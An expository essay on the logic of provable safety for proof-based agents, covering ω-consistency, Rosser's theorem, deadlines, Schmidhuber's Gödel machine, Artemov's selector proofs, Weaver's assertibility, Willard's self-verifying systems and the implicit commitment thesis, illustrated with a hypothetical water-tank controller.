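ω-consistency has another defect that matters for an agent that keeps adding axioms. If an agent adds axioms one at a time and the theory is consistent at every stage, then the theory with all the axioms is also consistent, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of them. The same holds for 1-consistency. Salehi proves that it can fail for ω-consistency, and an example follows from his other results. Start with PA plus "PA is ω-inconsistent", which says that some formula is a witness to ω-inconsistency. Then add the axioms "formula 0 is not a witness", "formula 1 is not a witness" and so on. All these additions are true and none is more complicated than Σ3,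 and adding true sentences of that kind never destroys ω-consistency. So the theory is ω-consistent after any finite number of additions. With all of them, it proves that there is a witness and rules out every candidate.

The truth of T's simpler theorems does not imply ω-consistency either. For any level m, Salehi constructs an ω-inconsistent theory whose Σm theorems are all true. He quotes Smoryński's remark about ω-consistency, "I find this notion to be pointless", and partly agrees. Smoryński seems right where safety guarantees are concerned. Someone with a Σ2 or Π3 goal can instead assume that T's Σ2 theorems are true. This assumption is weaker than ω-consistency, and it covers both classes by the same argument that showed 1-consistency covers Π2 as well as Σ1.

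### Why Gödel used it, and how Rosser did without it

Gödel introduced ω-consistency in 1931 as an assumption in his first incompleteness theorem. Under that assumption, T neither proves nor refutes a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "there is no T-proof of G".

If T is consistent, it does not prove G. A proof of G in T could be verified within T, so T would also prove that G is provable. That statement is equivalent to the negation of G, so T would be inconsistent.

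Showing that T does not refute G requires more than the consistency of T. If T refutes G, it proves "there is a T-proof of G". If T is also consistent, no such proof exists, and T proves of each number that it does not code one, so T is ω-inconsistent. *Proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem*, a short page on the Alignment Forum, uses ω-consistency only at this step. Consistency alone does not rule out refuting G. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that every sentence is provable in it, including its own G, and therefore refutes G.

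Gödel assumed more than he had to, since "There is a T-proof of G" is a Σ1 sentence and 1-consistency is therefore enough. Salehi notes that Gödel gave a still weaker condition on the last page of his paper, that T together with Con(T) is consistent.

In his informal introduction, Gödel assumed that every provable formula is true. He promised to replace this with "a purely formal and much weaker" assumption, ω-consistency. According to Lajevardi and Salehi, the change makes the theorem apply to more theories and lets mathematicians who distrust talk of mathematical truth accept the proof. Salehi adds that Gödel never explained why ω-consistency is much weaker than soundness, and suggests that the reason may be that arithmetic can express a theory's ω-consistency but not its soundness.

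The introduction also contains a step that works only under further assumptions. Gödel argues there that G is true because it says of itself that it is unprovable, and it is unprovable. Lajevardi and Salehi object that G "says" this only in the sense that T proves G equivalent to its own unprovability, and an unsound T can prove false equivalences. An example is the sentence "G and ¬Con(PA)" in the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), where G is that theory's Gödel sentence. The theory proves ¬Con(PA), so it proves that the longer sentence is equivalent to G, and from this that the longer sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. The longer sentence is unprovable, but it is false if PA is consistent. Lajevardi and Salehi prove that T is sound if and only if every sentence that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability is true.

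In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the assumption of ω-consistency from the first theorem by using a different sentence. His sentence R is equivalent in T to "for every T-proof of R, there is a T-proof of not-R with a smaller code". Suppose T is consistent. If T proves R, by a proof with code p, then no T-proof of not-R exists, and T can verify that none has a code below p. So T proves not-R, which contradicts its consistency. If T instead proves not-R, by a proof with code q, then no T-proof of R exists, and T can verify that none has a code up to q. So T proves that any proof of R has a code above q, and that q codes the smaller proof of not-R that R requires. T therefore proves R, which is again a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* can therefore state the first theorem for any consistent system with enough arithmetic.

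Rosser succeeded by replacing an unlimited search with a search below a known number. He could do this because any undecidable sentence would serve his purpose. A designer who wants the pump to stop can use the same method only if a goal with a limited search is an acceptable replacement for the original goal.

### Adding a deadline

The designers can get such a goal by adding a deadline, replacing "the pump eventually stops" with "the pump stops within a million steps". Running the model for a million steps settles whether the new statement is true, so a consistent T proves it only if it is true.

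If PA is consistent, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that the pump that waits for a contradiction in PA is still running after a million steps. The extended theory is then also consistent, so it does not prove that the pump stops within a million steps, and the controller never starts the pump. The theory still contains the false axiom ¬Con(PA), but the axiom no longer affects what the controller does.

Adding a deadline can also turn goals further down the table into Π1 sentences. "The lift answers every call within 1,000 steps" is Π1 because, for any given call, a finite check shows whether the lift came in time. The same is true of "from step 1,000,000 on, the level stays below 100". Even the Σ3 goal about lift programs becomes Π1 if the designers ask that one of the first ten programs answer every call within 1,000 steps. A counterexample would then be a list of ten calls, one for each program,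 that the programs don't answer in time, and a computation can check any list of ten calls.

However, the designers have to know a suitable bound, and the controller rejects anything that exceeds it. With a limit of a million steps, a pump that stops at step 1,000,001 counts as unsafe. A very high limit avoids this but gives only a weak guarantee. At a million steps a second, a limit of 10^30 steps would allow the pump to run for about 3 × 10^16 years.

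Proofs also become harder to find. One can often prove that a process must end even if one doesn't know when, for instance by showing that some whole number decreases at every stage. To prove that it ends by a deadline, one must also estimate how many stages there are and how long each one takes.

A deadline can vary with the task, say 1,000 steps for each floor the lift has to travel, but its formula must actually produce a number. Suppose the designers write "the pump stops within D steps, where D is the smallest number that codes a PA-proof of 0=1". PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that D exists and that the pump meets this deadline. If PA is consistent, there is no D, and the pump runs forever. Designers can avoid this by writing the deadline as an ordinary numeral or computing it with a PRA function, which always produces a value. However, some processes always finish even though no PRA function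 bounds their running time. One example is computing the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. PA proves that this computation always finishes. Designers would have to give up such processes or accept on other grounds that a larger bound exists.

For physical equipment, these drawbacks are mostly small. A lift that comes after ten thousand years is no better for the passenger than one that never comes, so a requirement that something "eventually" happens usually has an unstated time limit already. The deadline reply therefore succeeds against the pump argument. Designers who can state their deadlines do not need T to be sound, or even 1-consistent, to rely on what it proves about a program.

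### The Gödel machine

Deadlines do not help with axioms about the world, as one of the best-known designs for a self-improving agent shows. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. The machine's formal system, called A, contains arithmetic and probability theory, plus axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards, the machine's initial state and its utility function (the quantity it is to maximise, such as expected total reward).

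Before each rewrite, the machine must prove a "target theorem", namely that switching to the new program at a certain time gives higher utility than continuing with the current program, which would keep looking for other rewrites. The main result, the global optimality theorem, is that whenever the machine switches after proving a target theorem, the switch gives higher utility than waiting for a later alternative. This holds for any utility function that A can express, "assuming consistency of the underlying formal system".

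Schmidhuber's proof uses the consistency of A in one place, to argue that if the new program were not the best choice, the machine could not prove that switching gives higher expected reward. But inferring that A does not prove a statement because the statement is false requires A to be sound, at least for sentences of this kind.

The theorem, read literally, has a counterexample. Suppose A includes ¬Con(PA) and the machine runs forever. The machine has one chance to give up half a unit of reward to start a search for a contradiction in PA, and it receives one unit if the search succeeds. A proves that the search will succeed, and therefore that switching to the search program gains half a unit, so the machine switches. If PA is consistent, the machine loses half a unit and never receives the one-unit reward, even though A is consistent.

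A weaker form of the theorem can still hold if later rewards are discounted on a fixed schedule. In an environment that is a known program, one can then compute the value of each option to any desired accuracy. If switching is worse than waiting, a sufficiently accurate computation shows it, and a consistent A cannot prove the opposite. A consistent A could therefore prove a false target theorem only if the two options had exactly equal value, in which case switching loses nothing. So consistency guarantees that no rewrite makes things worse. Schmidhuber also states a version of his theorem with this weaker conclusion, for a machine that switches when it can prove that the new program is at least as good.

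All of this assumes that the axioms about hardware and environment are true. Under one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, goes up by one at each step, except at an overflow or a jump. Suppose a faulty chip always skips address 5,001. The axiom is false of this chip but still consistent, since a chip without the fault would satisfy it. The machine might prove that a rewrite is beneficial by relying on a safety check at address 5,001, which the faulty chip would never execute.

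Arithmetic offers no protection here, because no computation inside A reveals what a particular chip does.

Observation can reveal some of these errors. The machine has an instruction that turns the current contents of part of its memory into a theorem, which it can then use in proofs. If an axiom implies that a memory cell contains 1 and the machine reads a 0 there, A becomes inconsistent. From then on A proves every target theorem, including those for harmful rewrites. The assumption that A is consistent must therefore cover both its initial axioms and everything the machine will ever record. This is a strong assumption, but it does not guarantee that A's theorems are true. A target theorem compares the results of switching and not switching. Only one of these ever happens, so no record can contradict a false claim about the other.

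Schmidhuber acknowledges that real hardware makes errors, so he proposes a probabilistic version of the machine. He points out that this version avoids some problems of consistency, because a prediction with a probability below 1 does not contradict an observation that fails to match it. But this makes consistency easier to satisfy without making the axioms more accurate. For example, an axiom that gives a valve a 99.8% chance of closing, when the real chance is 2%, never contradicts an observation.

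He also discusses limits that follow from Gödel's theorems, which make the machine miss improvements that it cannot prove are improvements. False axioms cause the opposite problem, in which the machine proves that a harmful change is an improvement and then makes it. He argues that later rewrites won't be destructive because the machine makes the first rewrite only if it is provably useful for all the later ones too, which is a good argument if the axioms are true.

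In one of his sample theorems, certain readings imply that a particular input will have a probability above 99.8% at some step within the next 15,597. A derives this claim about future input from the axioms about the environment. If those axioms are wrong, the input may never arrive, even if A is consistent. For a claim about a program with such a short deadline, consistency would be enough, because A could run the program and check.

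## The view that a system can establish its own consistency after all

Gödel's second theorem concerns one sentence, Con(T), and only theories with a certain amount of arithmetic. Some logicians have therefore looked for ways around it. Sergei Artemov replaces Con(T) with an infinite series of simpler sentences. Nik Weaver has the system prove that its consistency is "assertible", which is weaker than proving consistency. Dan Willard gives up some arithmetic. Pavel Pudlák studies statements about proofs of limited length.

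The mathematics is correct in all four cases, but anyone who relies on the tank controller still has to assume something about its theory. Two of the approaches do help. Willard's systems can prove that the controller will avoid a harmful action, and limiting proof length makes the assumption weaker than Con(T).

### One sentence or a series

Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that Con(PA) is the wrong way to express the consistency of PA. A proof is a finite string, so its code is a standard number. Con(PA) begins with "for every x", and in a nonstandard model x also ranges over elements that code no real proof. Artemov instead expresses consistency as the series of statements "0 is not a proof of 0=1", "1 is not a proof of 0=1", and so on.

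The series is weaker than Con(PA). If PA is consistent, PA proves each member by a finite check, so adding the whole series to PA gives no new theorems. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that, for a wide range of consistent theories T, the series is compatible even with ¬Con(T). A contradiction between the two would use only finitely many members of the series, and T proves those.

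Nobody can write out infinitely many proofs, so Artemov needs a finite object that counts as a proof of the whole series. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, calls it a selector proof. It has two parts:

- The selector is a computable function that turns each number n into a PA-proof of the nth sentence. Artemov requires it to be primitive recursive, like the functions of PRA.
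- The verifier is a single PA-proof that the selector succeeds for every n.

Artemov points out that mathematicians use selector proofs all the time. Complete induction is the principle that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. No single sentence of PA covers all properties, so the textbook proof shows how to derive the principle for any given property. Artemov argues that anyone who rejects selector proofs would have to say that PA does not prove complete induction.

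### How PA produces the proofs

The natural argument for PA's consistency is that every line of a PA-proof is true and 0=1 is not. By Tarski's theorem, PA cannot state this argument in general. But for each number n there is a formula Tr_n that defines truth for sentences with at most n alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". Artemov's selector uses these partial truth definitions one proof at a time:

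1. Given a PA-proof D, compute an n large enough for every line of D.
2. Prove in PA that the axioms used in D satisfy Tr_n and that the rules of inference preserve this property. Every line of D then satisfies Tr_n.
3. Prove in PA that 0=1 does not satisfy Tr_n.
4. Conclude in PA that 0=1 is not a line of D.

A simple program can do this for any D, and PA proves that the program always succeeds.

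Gödel's theorem does not forbid this, because more complicated proofs D require more of PA's induction axioms. Artemov (*Non-Compact Proofs*, 2025) calls a selector proof compact if a finite list of PA's axioms is enough for all the proofs it produces. For any such list, PA proves that whatever follows from it is true. A compact selector proof of the series would therefore give a PA-proof of Con(PA), an observation he credits to Elijah Gadsby. So Gödel's theorem rules out only compact selector proofs of consistency.

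Artemov's survey *Provability of Consistency* presents the result as removing a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. Someone who has a PA-proof of a Π1 sentence normally has to assume that PA is consistent before concluding that the sentence is true. In *Serial Properties*, Artemov says this assumption can be dropped because PA proves its own consistency. If he were right, the tank controller's guarantee would need no condition if the controller used PA.

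### A selector for inconsistent theories

A much simpler selector takes n and checks whether it codes a T-proof of 0=1. If n does not, the selector writes out the check as a T-proof of that fact. If n does, the selector adds a few lines to that proof to derive "n is not a proof of 0=1", since everything follows from 0=1. T can prove that this procedure always works. Grobner gives the construction for every theory, consistent or not, whose axioms a program can list and which contains a modest amount of arithmetic.

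The same trick applies to the series of statements "the controller has not performed h by step n", where h is the harmful action that T proves unsafe. If the controller has not performed h by step n, T can prove this by replaying the run. If it has, it must have found a T-proof of Safe(h). Together with T's proof that h is unsafe, this gives a proof of 0=1, from which T can derive that the controller has not performed h by step n. So T has a selector proof that the controller never performs h. If T is inconsistent, the controller eventually performs h and floods the building, and the selector still produces valid T-proofs that it did not.

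Artemov himself says that the simple selector offers a "fake proof" when n codes a contradiction. He excludes it by also requiring a contentual proof that D contains no contradiction, that is, an ordinary mathematical argument understood through its meaning. The formal selector proof then confirms that this argument used no axioms beyond those of T. The survey defends the requirement by comparing it with the usual view of Gödel's theorem. Rosser's trick gives a "consistency" sentence that PA does prove, and logicians dismiss it because they judge, also informally, that it doesn't really express consistency.

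This defence is reasonable, but it does not help a controller that searches through strings. The simple selector and the one based on truth definitions both satisfy the formal definition, so no formal check of that definition can distinguish them.

Requiring the controller to accept only selectors built from truth definitions would not exclude inconsistent theories, because the construction works for them too. Artemov extends it to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA. Let T be the inconsistent theory formed by adding the axiom "inflow 60 is safe" to PA. Given a T-proof D of 0=1, the selector uses D to prove each line of D, derives that every line satisfies Tr_n, and produces a T-proof that D does not contain 0=1.

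Artemov accepts that the value of such a proof depends on how much one trusts T. That seems right, so the consistency assumption cannot be dropped. People find the contentual argument for PA convincing because they already accept PA's axioms as true, so the argument does not answer the old objection that a theory's proof of its own consistency is no evidence that the theory is consistent.

### What a selector proof amounts to

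Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, takes no side on whether Artemov's series is the right way to express consistency, but he proves a result that largely settles what a selector proof is worth to the controller. Suppose a computation can check F(n) for each n. Then the base theory proves that these two statements are equivalent:

- For every n, T proves F(n).
- If Con(T), then F(n) holds for every n.

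The first statement implies the second for the same reason that a consistent theory's Π1 theorems are true. Conversely, suppose that Con(T) implies F(n) for every n, and take any n. If F(n) is true, T proves it by computation. If F(n) is false, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including F(n).

Let F(n) be "after action a, the water level at step n is below 100". A selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), ... gives the base theory the theorem "if T is consistent, then a is safe". The designers already had this consistency-conditional guarantee for every action that T proves safe. If F(n) is instead "n is not a T-proof of 0=1", the theorem becomes "if Con(T), then Con(T)". Unsurprisingly, inconsistent theories have selector proofs of their own consistency.

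PA can express in one sentence that every member of the series is true, using a truth definition for simple sentences. In his paper on the consistency formula, Artemov proves in PA that this sentence is equivalent to Con(PA). So a designer who wants a single statement that the controller will never meet a contradiction still needs Con(PA). This weakens the comparison with complete induction, where no single sentence is available and a recipe is needed.

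Artemov would reply that the single sentence Con(PA) is too strong because it also covers nonstandard numbers. But Safe(a) also covers nonstandard steps in nonstandard models, and nobody concludes that it fails to express safety. In the standard model, Safe(a) is true exactly when the water stays below the rim at every real step, and Con(PA) is true exactly when no real proof in PA ends in 0=1.

The other theories T can certify in this way are also limited. According to Gadsby, a result of Aleksandar Ignjatović implies that T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves that Con(T) implies Con(W). If T is PA and W is PA + Con(PA), T cannot prove this implication, because PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PA therefore cannot selector-prove the consistency of PA + Con(PA), as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire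 each pointed out to Artemov in 2019. The same holds for every theory that contains PA + Con(PA). So a controller using PA cannot certify, even in Artemov's sense, the theory its designers would get by adding their assumption that PA is consistent. It can certify some smaller extensions of PA, such as PA with a weakened consistency statement known as slow consistency.

Experts have judged the philosophical significance differently. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), a survey by Cheng, credits Artemov with vindicating Hilbert's programme to some extent. Grobner, who extends the method to ZF (standard set theory without the axiom of choice), values it for identifying a kind of proof that is stronger than checking cases one at a time and weaker than proving Con(T). He says its importance does not lie in challenging Gödel's theorem.

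### Acting on selector proofs

The controller can still make some use of selector proofs. If T is consistent, the controller can also perform an action a when it finds a selector proof of the series "after a, the level at step n is below 100", while performing only safe actions. If the level reached 100 at some step k, running the selector on k would produce a T-proof that the level at step k is below 100. T would also refute that claim by computation, so T would be inconsistent.

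The new rule permits some safe actions that the old one did not. Let b be the action of starting a program that searches for a contradiction in T and opens the inlet fully if it finds one. Safe(b) is equivalent to Con(T). If T is consistent, it therefore does not prove Safe(b), and the original controller never performs b. The new controller does perform b, so its safety still depends on the consistency of T.

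The selector must be an explicit function that the controller could run. Suppose the controller instead accepted a T-proof of "for every n, there is a T-proof that the level at step n is below 100". If T is PA + ¬Con(PA), it proves that every sentence has a T-proof, so the controller would set the inflow to 60 and the tank would overflow. To rely on such claims, the designers would have to assume that T is 1-consistent. Artemov insists on explicit selectors for essentially this reason.

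Selector proofs may help more with goals of the form "every request is eventually answered". Gadsby lists several famous theorems that PA proves in each case but not in general. One is that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. These sequences start from any whole number and follow a simple arithmetical rule, usually growing enormously before they reach 0. Suppose a lift computes the Goodstein sequence starting from m before it answers call m. PA proves that the lift will answer call 1, call 2, and so on, and a program can supply these proofs, but PA does not prove that the lift will answer every call. A controller that deals with one call at a time could use the separate proofs, although the lift might take longer than a human lifetime to answer a call.

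### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* deals with agents directly. One example is a machine that may act once it has verified a certain sentence A. Its assistant, which uses the same theory, reports that it has proved A. Because of Löb's theorem, the machine cannot infer A from the report alone. It has to get the proof and check every line, although the result of the check is already certain. If the proof is astronomically long, the machine cannot act.

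Weaver's solution starts with a theory S that contains PA and adds a new predicate, "assertible". The idea is that a sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. The new axioms include these:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- If A and "if A, then B" are both assertible, then so is B.
- If A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.

A further axiom says that all the other axioms are assertible.

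Weaver leaves out the axiom "if A is assertible, then A" because it would lead to a contradiction for a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the first axiom and not assertible by its own definition, so L is false. With the omitted axiom, L would be true if it were assertible, so L would not be assertible, because L is false. But L is equivalent to "L is not assertible", so L would also be true. Weaver also drops the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, since it would make 0=1 assertible.

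The extended system proves that all its theorems are assertible, because the axioms are assertible and the rule of inference preserves assertibility. The system also uses the simple selector to prove that its own consistency is assertible. For every n, it proves that "n is not a proof of 0=1" has a proof, so each of these sentences is assertible. The axiom about "for every n" then combines them into one assertible sentence, the system's consistency statement. If the system could assert this sentence outright, it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent.

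Weaver changes the rule for acting so that the agent can use such results. Whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" also permits it. The machine in the example can then act on its assistant's report that A is provable, because this implies that A is assertible.

For the tank, however, this change requires a stronger assumption about the theory. Let S be PA + ¬Con(PA). The extended system proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that 0=1 is provable and therefore assertible. It follows that "inflow 60 is safe" is assertible, and under Weaver's rule the controller sets the inflow to 60. If PA is consistent, the original controller performs only safe actions, even with the same false axiom.

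Weaver points out this failure himself. He shows that the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible, but only on the assumption that S is sound. Designers who use his rule therefore assume that S is sound instead of assuming that it is consistent. This may be acceptable for PA, but it is riskier for a theory to which the designers have added their own axioms.

"Assertible consistency" is also weak in itself. If S is consistent, counting every sentence as assertible, including 0=1, satisfies all of Weaver's axioms. The axioms therefore allow the system's inconsistency to be assertible too.

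### Willard's systems

Any theory can be made to prove its own consistency by adding the axiom "there is no proof of 0=1 from the other axioms together with this sentence". The logician Stephen Kleene showed how to express this self-reference in arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, though, the resulting theory is inconsistent if it has enough arithmetic.

Willard looked for theories with too little arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) starts with a theory A such as PA and builds a new system that proves all of A's Π1 theorems, rewritten in terms of subtraction and division. The system does not prove that multiplication is total, i.e. that any two numbers have a product.

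The system can still express facts about multiplication. For positive numbers, "x times y is z" means that z divided by x is y and (z − 1) divided by x is less than y, with both results rounded down. The system can prove that 12 times 9 is 108, and that if x times y is z then y times x is also z. But it cannot prove that every x and y have a product.

How much more arithmetic the system must give up depends on which proofs it certifies. Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, summarises the results:

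| What the system proves total | What is known about its proof of its own consistency |
|---|---|
| Adding one, addition and multiplication | Most such systems cannot prove it even for tableau proofs |
| Adding one and addition | Some can prove it for tableau proofs, but no natural one can for ordinary proofs |
| Adding one | No natural system can prove it for ordinary proofs |
| None of these | Some can prove it for ordinary proofs |

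A tableau proof derives a contradiction from the denial of its conclusion without using previously proved theorems as steps. Such proofs can be much longer than ordinary ones. Willard also allows an intermediate version in which a proof may reuse Π1 and Σ1 theorems. If proofs may also reuse theorems one level more complex, the system can no longer prove its own consistency. A system that proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs cannot prove that every number has a successor, so it cannot rule out a largest number.

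Willard explains the importance of multiplication by comparing growth rates. Starting from 2, doubling n times gives 2^(n+1), which has about n binary digits, while squaring n times gives 2^(2^n), which has about 2^n. Gödel's self-referential argument against tableau consistency requires numbers that grow like the second sequence. Willard asks how natural such numbers are, given that their digits outnumber the atoms in the universe once n exceeds 100. That threshold is too low, since 2^100 is about 10^30 and the universe is usually estimated to contain about 10^80 atoms, but the claim holds from n = 266.

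Willard's systems cannot prove that the product of two numbers always exists, but this may matter little for engineering. They can prove that multiplication always gives a result when it rounds, as in floating-point arithmetic, or when it returns the left and right halves of the product as two separate numbers. That is enough for a tank controller with 64-bit numbers. The limitation matters more for goals of the form "every request is eventually answered", because it also prevents the systems from proving that many ordinary computations finish.

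In PRA, Con(T) is equivalent to the reflection principle for Π1 sentences, but in Willard's systems the two are not equivalent. The argument for equivalence in PRA extends one proof into a longer one, and a system that does not prove that numbers can keep growing cannot always do this. Willard shows that even his weakest systems, if consistent, cannot prove "if this is provable, then it is true" for every Π1 sentence. So although they can prove their own consistency, they cannot prove that whatever they prove safe is safe.

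These systems do prove a limited version, which Willard calls the tangibility reflection principle. In one form of the principle, if the system proves a Π1 sentence, then the sentence holds for all numbers up to x, provided there is a number a little larger than x. For any particular x, such as 10^30, the system can prove that there is a larger number.

This gives the tank controller a guarantee that PA and ZFC cannot provide. Suppose h makes the tank overflow at step 40. By the limited principle, if the system proved Safe(h), the level would stay below the rim for the first 40 steps. The system can compute that the tank overflows at step 40, so it proves that it has no proof of Safe(h), and therefore that the controller will never perform h. It can also prove that, for any action on the controller's list, if it proves the action safe, then the action will be safe for the first 10^30 steps.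 At a million steps a second, this is much longer than any tank will last, but the proof requires that the numbers the system covers be large enough to code the tank's behaviour over that time.

The designers, though, should not believe these theorems just because the system proves them. The system proves its own consistency from a self-referential axiom that Willard's construction includes. If A is inconsistent, the new system will still prove the same things about itself, and will also prove that every action is safe. The axiom is trustworthy because Willard separately proves, in ordinary mathematics, that the new system is consistent. That proof needs an assumption about A. The 2001 paper describes the results for any consistent A, while the later article states its theorem for an A whose axioms are true of the standard numbers. A designer who starts with PA therefore still relies on at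 least the consistency of PA.

### Proofs up to a fixed length

The capped controller reads proofs of at most N symbols, so its guarantee requires only that T have no contradiction below a certain length, which is weaker than Con(T). If the controller found a proof of Safe(h) within the cap, combining it with T's refutation of Safe(h) would give a contradiction about as long as the two together. Suppose the cap is 1,000 symbols and the refutation takes 4,000, or 100 for each of the 40 steps. Then PRA proves that if T has no contradiction of up to about 5,000 symbols, the controller never performs h.

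This condition is weaker than consistency. Even if T has a contradiction a million symbols long, the controller will leave h alone as long as T has no short one. If the goal has a deadline, designers can extend this guarantee to every action on the list. For a deadline of a million steps, again at 100 symbols per step, T must have no contradiction of up to roughly 10^8 symbols, but without a deadline there is no such limit on length.

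T itself can prove the weaker condition. Checking every string up to the given length would take far too long, but according to Grobner, Pudlák showed in 1986 that much shorter proofs exist. For theories including PA and ZF, the length of T's proof that it has no contradiction of up to M symbols need grow no faster than some fixed power of M. If the length were M squared, the proof for M = 5,000 would have 25 million symbols, which a computer could easily store and check.

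So T has a proof of manageable length that the capped controller will never perform h. The controller may not be able to read this proof, because 25 million symbols is far above its cap. Raising the cap would let the controller read it, but the controller would then need a proof about longer contradictions, and that proof might exceed the new cap.

A more serious problem is that the short proof is a proof in T. If T has a contradiction of up to 5,000 symbols, T can also prove that it has none, by adding a few lines to the contradiction. Finding the proof therefore does not show whether T has a short contradiction. Checking every string up to the limit would show this without relying on T, but the check is possible only for very small limits. For realistic limits, the designers still have to assume that T has no short contradiction.

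Designers also have to specify the limit as an actual number. A theorem of Pudlák's, which Willard (2011) describes in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, rules out vaguer limits such as "no proof of feasible length is a contradiction", where adding one symbol to a feasible proof always gives another feasible proof. The theorem covers any property of numbers for which T proves that 0 has it, that n + 1 has it whenever n does, and that every number below one with the property has it too. If T is consistent and has basic addition and multiplication, it cannot prove that no number with the property codes an ordinary proof of 0=1.

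### One proof at a time

For each particular number m and sentence φ, PA proves "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ", a principle that Artemov traces to a lecture Gödel gave in 1938. If m does code such a proof, PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If it does not, PA proves this by computation, and the conditional follows because its first part is false. An agent that has a proof of φ can therefore use φ within its theory without any general principle of trust.

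Artemov's selector adds a certificate that this particular proof is not a proof of 0=1. The certificate is of little use to the controller, which can already tell from the last line of its proof that it proves Safe(a). The danger is that a is unsafe and that T also proves that a is unsafe, perhaps in a much longer proof that nobody has found. A certificate for the first proof does not rule out the second, and if T is inconsistent, the selector will produce a certificate even for a proof of 0=1.

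Acting on proofs that nobody has yet seen requires a separate assurance that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T cannot prove this for every sentence if it is consistent. An agent needs this assurance to accept a report that a proof exists without reading the proof, or to delegate to a successor. The tank's owner needs it too, because she has to decide whether to switch on the controller before it has found any proofs.

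## Whether trust in consistency comes with using a theory or has to be earned

The tank's owner cannot get Con(T) from the controller, so she has to accept it on other grounds. On one view, anyone who accepts T's axioms is already committed to Con(T) and needs no further argument. On another, she needs evidence, such as a proof in a theory she trusts for different reasons or a long record of use without a contradiction.

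Someone who uses a theory T does seem to be committed to Con(T), but this commitment adds nothing to the trust she already had in the axioms. If T is inconsistent, she is still committed to Con(T), and she is wrong. How much risk remains depends on the evidence for T's consistency, which is strong for Peano arithmetic (PA) and much weaker for axioms that designers write themselves.

### Accepting the axioms and accepting Con(T)

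In 1991 the logician Solomon Feferman described a way to generate larger and larger systems whose acceptability is "implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, traces the implicit commitment thesis to this tradition. According to the thesis, anyone who accepts a system T is committed to accepting statements that express its soundness, even though these do not follow from its axioms. Con(T) is the weakest of these statements. Adding them to T produces a new system, to which the thesis applies again.

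The implicit commitment thesis is plausible because it sounds odd to say "I accept all the axioms of PA, but PA may be inconsistent". The usual argument for it is that the axioms are true and the rules of logic preserve truth, so every theorem is true, and 0=1 is false and therefore not a theorem. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) objects that this argument needs a theory of truth in addition to T. Con(T) would then follow from T plus the theory of truth, so the commitment would no longer be implicit in T.

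Brauer's argument is instead about doubt. He calls a person mathematically certain of a statement if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it.

1. Suppose that someone is mathematically certain of T's axioms, under a description of them that she understands.
2. A ground for doubting "if φ is provable in T, then φ" would have to make it plausible that T proves φ and φ is nevertheless false.
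3. But a ground for doubting something that follows from the axioms is also a ground for doubting the axioms, and she has none.
4. So she is in a position to be certain that if φ is provable in T, then φ. With 0=1 as φ, this is Con(T).

His example is Robinson arithmetic, a short list of simple axioms about addition and multiplication that is strong enough for Gödel's theorem to apply. The argument works there because it is hard to think of a mathematical reason to doubt those axioms.

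It does not help an owner who is unsure about T. If T is inconsistent, there are grounds for doubting its axioms, even if no one has found those grounds. An owner can therefore be certain of T in Brauer's sense only if T is consistent, so if she wonders about Con(T), she is also wondering whether she is certain of T.

Brauer doubts that the argument extends to theories that people believe with less than certainty. If "justified" replaced "certain", the argument would imply that nobody can justifiably believe an inconsistent theory. This seems too strict, since people can have good reasons for axioms that turn out to clash. He considers two weaker arguments for such theories. The first is the practical argument that relying on T is pointless if everything follows from it. He replies that the shortest proof of a contradiction might be too long for anyone to reach, and that needing Con(T) to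 be true is not a reason to believe it. The second is that people engaged in mathematical inquiry have an entitlement, or default right, to presuppose that their theories are consistent. Brauer accepts this, but an entitlement is weaker than a justification.

The practical argument describes the tank's owner best. By switching on the controller, she agrees in advance to act on every safety proof it finds, and for Π1 goals, all such proofs are reliable exactly when Con(T) is true. Relying on Con(T) doesn't make it more likely to be true, nor does it require her to believe that T describes anything real. Castaldo and Głowacki (2024), in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, argue that even someone who accepts a theory merely as an instrument takes on non-trivial commitments, though weaker ones than someone who accepts it as a foundation.

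### From each proof to every proof

Łełyk and Nicolai (2022), in *A theory of implicit commitment*, give two axioms for the minimum that someone is committed to by accepting a theory. Under the first, her commitments stay the same if she rewrites the theory's axioms in a way that obviously leaves the theory unchanged. Under the second, she is committed to "for every n, φ(n)" if the theory itself proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all among its axioms.

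Together these yield a reflection principle. For each number m, T proves "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ", the principle that Artemov traces to Gödel. Adding all these theorems to the axioms adds no new theorems, and T can prove that every one of them is now an axiom. So she is committed to the general statement that if any number codes a proof of φ, then φ. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) describes the result as a lower bound, meaning that whoever accepts these principles is committed at least to uniform reflection, the version that also covers formulas with a variable.

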